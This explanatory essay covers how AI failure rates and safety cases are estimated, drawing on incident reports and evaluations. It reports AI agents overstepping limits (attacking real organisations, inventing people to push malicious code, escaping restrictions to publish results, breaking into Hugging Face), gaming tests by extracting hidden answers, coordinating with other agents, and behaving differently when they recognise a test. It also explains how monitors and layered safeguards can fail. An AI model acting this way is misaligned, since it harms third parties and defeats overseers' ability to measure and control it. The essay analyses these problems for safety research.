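Correlation also changes the danger, even when the average rate stays the same. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking someone in a given week. If they act independently, they will average 1.2 attacks a week, and a 100-week trial will reveal the problem almost at once. If they always act together, they will make no attacks in most weeks and 1,200 in one week out of 1,000, so a 100-week trial would have about a 90% chance of showing no attacks. The clusters of Waymo failures at roadworks were a milder form of correlated failure.

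### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for the change. The project's maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

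Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. For a 95% interval we can use Wilson's method, which finds the two true rates p at which the observed rate would be 1.96 standard errors away:

|0.082 − p| = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/122).

The solutions are 4.5% and 14.4%, but this interval combines models that behaved very differently. All 19 unsanctioned actions came from GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's all happened in one run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have been Mythos 5's.

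| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If the correlation between runs were only 0.1, Mythos 5's 43 runs would be equivalent to about eight independent runs, and its interval would widen to roughly 5% to 55%.

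The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. Someone using the same model to plan a holiday has the filters on and a task that can be done, so the 8% does not apply. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

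The result does apply quite directly to the people who run these tests. AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters have been common practice in tests of the most advanced models. A laboratory that did another 100 similar runs with Mythos 5 under these conditions would have had good reason to expect more incidents. AISI now plans to restrict internet access and monitor its agents while they work.

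### Eleven hours or 270

The same test runs can produce very different results depending on how the tester scores them. AISI's figure is 10 failures if we count runs, 19 if we count actions, and only a few if we count connected lines of activity. The scoring method made a larger difference in a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR (2026) measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can run. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

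| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust.

Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 7 honestly, fails 5 honestly and cheats on 8. Its success rate is 35% if cheating counts as failure, 58% if the tester drops those attempts and 75% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

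Dropping the attempts in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. Cheating helps a model most when it cannot find an honest solution, so leaving out those attempts probably removes the tasks it would have failed. In METR's case, it also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR's usual rule makes sense for a customer who wants work done properly. It is less cautious when a company uses the result to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because a model that can find and exploit bugs in its test has shown a different worrying ability. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other test results and the long-term trend.

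### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can separate test results from behaviour in use even when the tasks, tools and scoring are right. Suppose a model recognises a share d of its tests, fails at rate a in the tests it recognises, and fails at rate u in the rest. Then

measured failure rate = d × a + (1 − d) × u.

If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, a is zero, and only the unrecognised tests reveal anything about its behaviour in use. A tester who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can then claim much less than the rule of three suggests:

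| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that count | 95% upper bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

This is still generous, since it assumes that the unrecognised tests are a fair sample of real use.

Finding d is the hard part. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. First, they gave separate copies of the model a transcript and asked whether it came from a test. Second, they searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment. Third, they searched that reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about how others would score or oversee its answer. The tests for scheming are meant to detect a model secretly pursuing its own aims, and those for reward hacking are meant to detect a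 model getting credit without doing the task as intended.

| | Real conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 62% | 76% |

For the scheming tests, d could therefore be anywhere from about 27% to nearly 100%. The low figure excludes any recognition that the model did not write down. The high figure measures what the model can do when asked, and the model may not consider the question unprompted. Of 3,000 clean tests, about 2,200 would count at the low figure and fewer than one at the high figure.

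A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such recognition has already influenced the results of tests that judge a model's alignment by its behaviour, citing work on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Training can make the problem worse. In a September 2025 paper, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for scheming, studied o3. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of the alignment training in that study at least doubled the model's evaluation awareness. An earlier model had mentioned a possible test in only 1% or 2% of its answers.

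An increase like that can look like an improvement in behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of the others. If it recognises 45% of tests before training and 90% afterwards, its measured failure rate drops from 5.5% to 1%, but users would see no change.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI would probably have noticed anything worse. If a future model showed far less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders testing a finished model cannot tell whether it misbehaves less or hides it better without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

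But recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their scorer at length, so they had clearly recognised the evaluation, and they attacked a real company because of it. An agent that thinks it is in a fictional exercise might also do things it would otherwise refuse. AISI has not yet established how far this explains its own incident. In the formula, a can be larger than u, and the test then overstates the failure rate in use.

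### Tests made from real use

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often identified tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Their method avoids this by replaying real ChatGPT conversations. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The other two measures of test awareness were also close to their levels in real use.

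The replayed conversations also gave better forecasts than a more traditional test built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, replaying predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The traditional test did so in 7 of 13, about the rate expected by chance.

Replaying is harder for agents, because what an agent does next depends on the files and websites its tools return. If the new model acted on live systems, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, and used a language model to judge which continuation of each session was real and which was simulated. At first the judge picked the simulated one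 as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

A more capable judge or agent might still notice differences. Old sessions also come from old models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model built to work alone for very long periods behaved differently from OpenAI's earlier models. The earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction. The new one once spent an hour finding a way around a restriction to publish its results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only on OpenAI's internal chat. A test that ended after half an hour would have recorded no failure, however many times OpenAI repeated it. Records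 of agents that worked alone also would not have contained a message board with hundreds of other agents on it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what models can do.

Outside testers also lack recent conversations, which only the developer has. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data, and about 64% of the time they correctly predicted which of two models would do better. WildChat is therefore useful for a rough check on common misbehaviour in chat, but it dates from 2023 and 2024 and cannot represent the long tasks people now give to agents.

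OpenAI's other response is to treat early use as part of the test. It paused staff access to the long-running model, built new tests from observed failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both results come from incidents OpenAI already knew about, so they give little idea of how often the monitors would catch a new kind of failure.

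### Looking for recognition inside the model

A developer can also try to measure directly whether the model recognises tests, instead of disguising them. Researchers compare the model's internal calculations on tests and on real conversations, look for a pattern that distinguishes the two, then suppress that pattern and run the tests again. This is an attempt to reduce d in the formula to zero, so that the measured rate equals u. If misbehaviour rises from 1% to 10%, the first tests probably missed most of it because the model recognised them.

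The comparison needs a control, because interfering with a model's calculations can make it behave worse for unrelated reasons. Researchers can suppress other patterns of similar strength and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. No change is harder to interpret, because the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or the researchers may have suppressed only part of what it uses to recognise one. The pattern may also reflect something that only tends to accompany tests, such as the exam-style format that Williams and colleagues noticed. Suppressing it would then leave other clues in place. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

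## Safety cases for frontier AI models

AI companies also worry about harms that have never happened, such as a model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or sabotaging the company that runs it. There are no events to count, so nobody can measure a failure rate. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, have begun to write safety cases instead, which combine test results with other reasons to think the harm will not occur.

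*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a rationale that the chance of a catastrophe during a set period of use is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. One trial is therefore a whole period in which a company runs all its copies of a model. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.1% would take 3,000 such periods without a catastrophe, all with much the same model.

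In their framework, the developer first describes everything it plans to run, including monitoring software and the staff who review flagged output. It lists the outcomes it must prevent and defends its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model. Then it assesses how each part of the system could cause those outcomes, alone or with other parts. It can also assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. As with Concorde, a longer list of routes to disaster leaves less allowable risk for each. With 20 routes and a total limit of 0.1%, each may contribute only 0.005% on average.

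### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds. The last column shows what a measured rate could contribute to each.

| Argument | Claim | What testers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting | How often it succeeds at related tasks |
| Control | It could not cause the harm with the current safeguards in place | How often mock attacks get past the safeguards |
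| Trustworthiness | It could cause the harm, but reliably behaves as intended | How often it misbehaves in tests |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | How often the advisers have been right before |

In a control argument, the developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model will try to cause harm using the best strategy available to them. The rate at which ordinary users cause harm is then irrelevant, and the developer has to show that even a determined attempt would fail.

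A trustworthiness argument most closely resembles the failure-rate arguments in earlier cases and has the same weaknesses. Some inputs are too rare to appear in a test, and distribution shift can occur, for example if users collectively put more effort into getting round a model's safety training than the testers did. A developer might avoid both problems by showing that the model is not deliberately waiting for a chance to misbehave, or by detecting from its internal calculations whether it represents an action as harmful. Clymer and colleagues think either approach would probably need fundamental advances in research.

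They expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, and later on trustworthiness and deference, as models became more capable.

### Arguing that a model could not do it

The best arguments from inability do not involve testing. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. The argument holds whatever the operators do. Nothing comparable limits what a language model can do, so its developers have to argue from tasks it failed.

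Suppose a company wants to show that a model could not copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. A red team, people who play the attacker, lists the ways this might happen. It then designs proxy tasks that should be easier than self-copying, such as renting a server and installing a small program on it with no security measures to get past. The company trains the model on these tasks and tests it. If the model still fails, the company reasons that it cannot copy itself, because a model that could would have managed the proxy tasks.

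The reasoning is valid, but each of its premises can fail:

- The proxy tasks must really be easier. A model that cannot install the program itself might persuade a person to do it.
- The model must be doing its best. A model may fail because nobody found the right instructions, or because it is holding back. The usual remedy is to train it on human demonstrations of the task. Clymer and colleagues regard failure after such training as strong evidence of inability, at least for the methods in the demonstrations. Failure after trial-and-error training is weaker evidence.
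- The red team must be about as inventive as the people it imitates. Users may combine the model with other software that makes it more capable, and the red team is unlikely to find the best combination.
- The model must stay incapable for as long as the company runs it, even if it learns or the company modifies it.

The number of attempts a user can make also matters. If a model fails a proxy task 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

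Inability can also disappear quickly. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, and the model must complete all of them without help:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A new version of a model that completes 90% of steps instead of 50% is less than twice as likely to complete each one, but about 360 times as likely to finish a ten-step project, assuming that the steps are independent and the model gets one try at each. So a developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't carry out a harmful project needs a wide margin, and has to repeat the tests whenever the model improves.

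In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) could still argue that the model was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. The following June, METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. The two figures measure different things, but few companies could now base a safety case on their models being unreliable at tasks longer than tens of minutes.

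OpenAI no longer relies on inability arguments for cyberattacks. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg brief, reports that by December 2025 the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk and planning to reduce that risk with several layers of safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have a "critical" level of cyber capability, the top of its scale, and required its strictest security for any work involving them. A company that assumes its model is dangerous does not have to prove exactly how capable the model is, but it does need a convincing argument from control or trustworthiness.

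### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, is one of the most developed examples. It assesses the risk that a model doing real work inside an organisation, such as writing code, will misuse its access on its own initiative and so contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's main claim, that this risk is very low but not negligible, rests on three claims about the model. The table sorts the main steps of the argument by what supports them.

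| Step | Rests mainly on |
|---|---|
| Claim 1: dangerous goals were unlikely even before testing | Judgement |
| Experience with earlier models | A track record, but a short one |
| The behaviour that training rewards | Assumptions about how training shapes a model's goals |
| The difficulty of producing consistently or subtly misaligned models for research | Experiments, and an assumption that accidents are no more likely to succeed than deliberate attempts |
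| Claim 2: the alignment assessment found no dangerous, consistent goals | Judgement about the test results |
| Findings from tests before release | Measured rates of misbehaviour |
| Training did not spoil the tests | Judgement |
| Claim 3: the model could not undermine the assessment | Judgement |
| Limited reliability on complex tasks | Measured success rates |
| Realistic tests, and limited effects of evaluation awareness | Partly measurement, partly assumptions about the model |

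Test results can become unreliable if the test material gets into the training data, or if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes. The second problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people make it a target.

Measured rates therefore enter near the bottom of the argument, and none of them is a rate of sabotage. To see how the claims fit together, let c be the chance that the model had dangerous goals before the assessment (Claim 1). Let d be the chance that the assessment would expose those goals if the model did not interfere (Claim 2), and u the chance that a model with such goals could defeat the assessment (Claim 3). If a safe model always passes, the chance that a model has dangerous goals after passing is

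c[1 − d(1 − u)] / [1 − cd(1 − u)].

With d at 90%, and invented values for the other two, this gives:

| Chance that a dangerous model could defeat the assessment | Starting from c = 1% | Starting from c = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 10% |

If the model can always defeat the assessment, passing it provides no evidence of safety and leaves the assessor's prior expectation unchanged. Researchers could estimate d by checking whether the assessment exposes models that colleagues have given hidden goals, but they have no similar way to measure c. As with flight-control software, most of the confidence comes from what the assessor believed beforehand.

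In Clymer and colleagues' terms, Claims 1 and 2 are about trustworthiness and Claim 3 is about inability. The report on Opus 4 relied more on inability. Two of its three general claims were that the model was unreliable on complex tasks and that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks. The third was that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. For Opus 4.6, the model's limited reliability only supported the argument that the model could not fool its testers. That claim is narrower than being unable to do harm, and probably easier to defend for now. But it will weaken as models improve, and the evidence for trustworthiness will weaken with it.

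Anthropic gave METR unredacted versions of both reports. METR endorsed the overall assessment of Opus 4 but had doubts about the claim that the model could not hide its reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear, though further analysis could have improved it in places. Such a review shows that the public version fairly represents what the company knows, but it cannot supply a failure rate that the company does not have.

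Anthropic has since included the same kind of assessment in regular company-wide reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that the August edition covers events only up to 15 July, and says a month's delay now seems long.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most safety cases support a decision to release a product. On 28 September 2026, after its agents had escaped their restrictions more than once, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases earlier, during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

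The documents would cover three kinds of safeguard: training the model to behave well, isolating it from outside systems, and monitoring what it does. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

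A training run is harder to defend as safe than a finished model because training changes the system, so good behaviour at the start is weak evidence about the final model. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI therefore relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own behaviour after release. It uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, another may prevent or limit the harm.

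Multiplying the layers' failure rates together is unreliable, as it is for separately written versions of a flight program. Suppose 99% of escape attempts are clumsy and 1% are clever, and each of three layers misses 1 in 1,000 of the clumsy attempts and half of the clever ones. Tested separately, each layer misses about 0.6% of all attempts, so multiplication suggests that about 1 attempt in 4.7 million gets past all three. The true figure is about 1 in 800, because one in eight clever attempts gets through.

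OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. It resumed frontier training three days later, on 1 October, with tighter security and no internet access, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if fully implemented.

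### What the vehicle field already requires

Makers of self-driving cars have had a standard for safety cases for longer: the American standard UL 4600, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument that the vehicle is safe for a given application in a given environment. Koopman and Widen trace this wording to a British defence standard. They also point out that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as determined in the safety case, so the company that writes the case also decides what counts as safe. The standard partly compensates for this with long lists of points to consider, and it highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. An older car standard, ISO 26262, does not explicitly require this, and carmakers usually deal with hazards one at a time.

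California's 2026 rules for automated driving also leave much to the company. The DMV requires a comprehensive description of the safety case, including how the evidence supports it, but not all of the evidence, which may be long and highly technical. It does not prescribe a standard, because no single one covers automated driving, but companies must say which standards and methods they used. The DMV also removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, since a company has to keep revising the case as the system changes.

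A safety case for a car differs from one for a language model mainly because its writer knows roughly where the car will drive and what counts as a crash, and can check the argument against crashes and miles driven after release. It is not necessarily stricter. The same general-purpose model may help with homework and run a company's servers. Bloomfield and Rushby note that American regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software separately, because the danger depends on what the software controls.

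### Objections from dependability engineers

Bloomfield and Rushby have worked for decades on critical systems such as flight controls, and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They describe themselves as outsiders to AI research. They criticize AI companies partly for adopting safety cases without the practices that make them useful.

Some consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards of safety cases. People writing an argument that their system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and a long, orderly document can make weak evidence look strong. They usually work for a company that wants to go ahead with the system.

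An assessor has to judge both how safe a system is and how likely that judgement is to be right. Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing, red-teaming and similar methods give very low confidence in a learned system, and that no theory yet turns their results into a quantified level of confidence. Even if a red team finds no successful attack, concluding that attackers will not find one either requires a theory of how thorough the search was. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a system needing a failure rate of one per billion hours requires different engineering methods, not just more effort with everyday ones.

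Their third objection is to relying on the learned component itself. When companies find dangerous behaviour, they usually retrain the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that the field has moved in the wrong direction, from assuring the "safe use of AI" to assuring "safe AI".

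Aviation suggests that even thorough testing of the model would miss many hazards. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its specification. The failures came from bad requirements, as in the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not guarded against a single faulty sensor. Writing down what could go wrong is therefore as important as testing, and it is very hard to do for a model whose uses nobody knows in advance.

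Some of this criticism is now out of date. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of separate protective components or defence in depth in any company framework, but OpenAI's proposal includes several layers of protection and a dissenting report. Bloomfield and Rushby's point about confidence still applies, since neither Anthropic's case nor OpenAI's proposal includes a method for calculating the chance that its conclusion is wrong.

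### Writing down the doubts

To counter confirmation bias, Bloomfield and Rushby make doubts part of the argument. A "defeater" is a stated reason why a step might be wrong. One defeater for Anthropic's Claim 3 would be that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. The safety case's writers must either refute the defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. It stays in the document, so a reviewer with the same doubt can see how they answered it.

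They also want assessors to ask whether they would have seen the same evidence if the claim were false. In the earlier calculation with d at 90%, a dangerous model that cannot interfere passes the assessment 10% of the time and a safe one always passes, so a pass is ten times as likely from a safe model. If a dangerous model has a 50% chance of defeating the assessment, it passes 55% of the time. The ratio drops to 1.8, and the same pass is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

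People who did not write the safety case can write the opposing argument. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators review each safety case alongside a "risk case" arguing that the system is unsafe. OpenAI's dissenting report is a version of this, though its author works for the same company. METR is independent of Anthropic, but Anthropic chose to invite it and decided what to share. Neither arrangement gives an outsider the power to stop a release, as an aviation regulator can stop an aircraft from entering service. All of these methods also depend on someone thinking of the right objection.

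### A simpler component as a guard

The other remedy is to trust the learned component less. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends surrounding the component with guards, simple programs that can block a dangerous command, so that the safety case depends mainly on the guards.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Boeing 777 pairs its complex main flight controller with a second one, based on the simpler design of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within that design's limits. Simplicity matters because proofs take a lot of work. Engineers needed some 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years to prove the correctness of one operating-system core of about 10,000 lines.

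A guard for a self-driving car is harder to build because it has to detect obstacles. Jackson and colleagues want it to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. They think an ordinary guard cannot do all three. If it brakes when at least 10% of its laser readings show something close ahead, falling snow may stop the car on an empty road, but if the threshold is 90%, it may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle would solve this, but would be too complex to verify.

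In their solution, the learned system finds the evidence and the guard checks it. To drive on, the learned system must submit a set of laser readings that reached past the danger zone without hitting anything. The guard checks that they cover the path densely enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. The sensor signs each reading digitally, so the learned system can choose which readings to submit but can't invent them. In snow, it can pick readings that passed between the flakes, so the guard does not need to recognize snow. The method still depends on working sensors and brakes, and it covers only dangers that such evidence can rule out. For example, laser readings can show that a lane is clear, but not whether a police officer has told the car to wait.

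For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is a barrier that doesn't depend on interpreting the agent's behavior, such as a network with no route to the internet. Engineers can check such a barrier by conventional means, but they have to do it well. The escape that led OpenAI to pause its training in September exploited a misconfiguration, and the following month METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

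Customers also want agents that can read their email, search the web and run commands. A guard for such an agent must judge whether a particular message or command is harmful. Nobody can write a simple rule for that, so the guard needs a learned model of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same problem for cars, and argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that nobody can assure the accuracy of a learned picture of the world. They suggest using several different guards and restricting each to a narrow task. A learned guard may still be much easier to test than the agent it monitors, but it has a failure rate, which testers have to measure against agents that may be trying to get past it.
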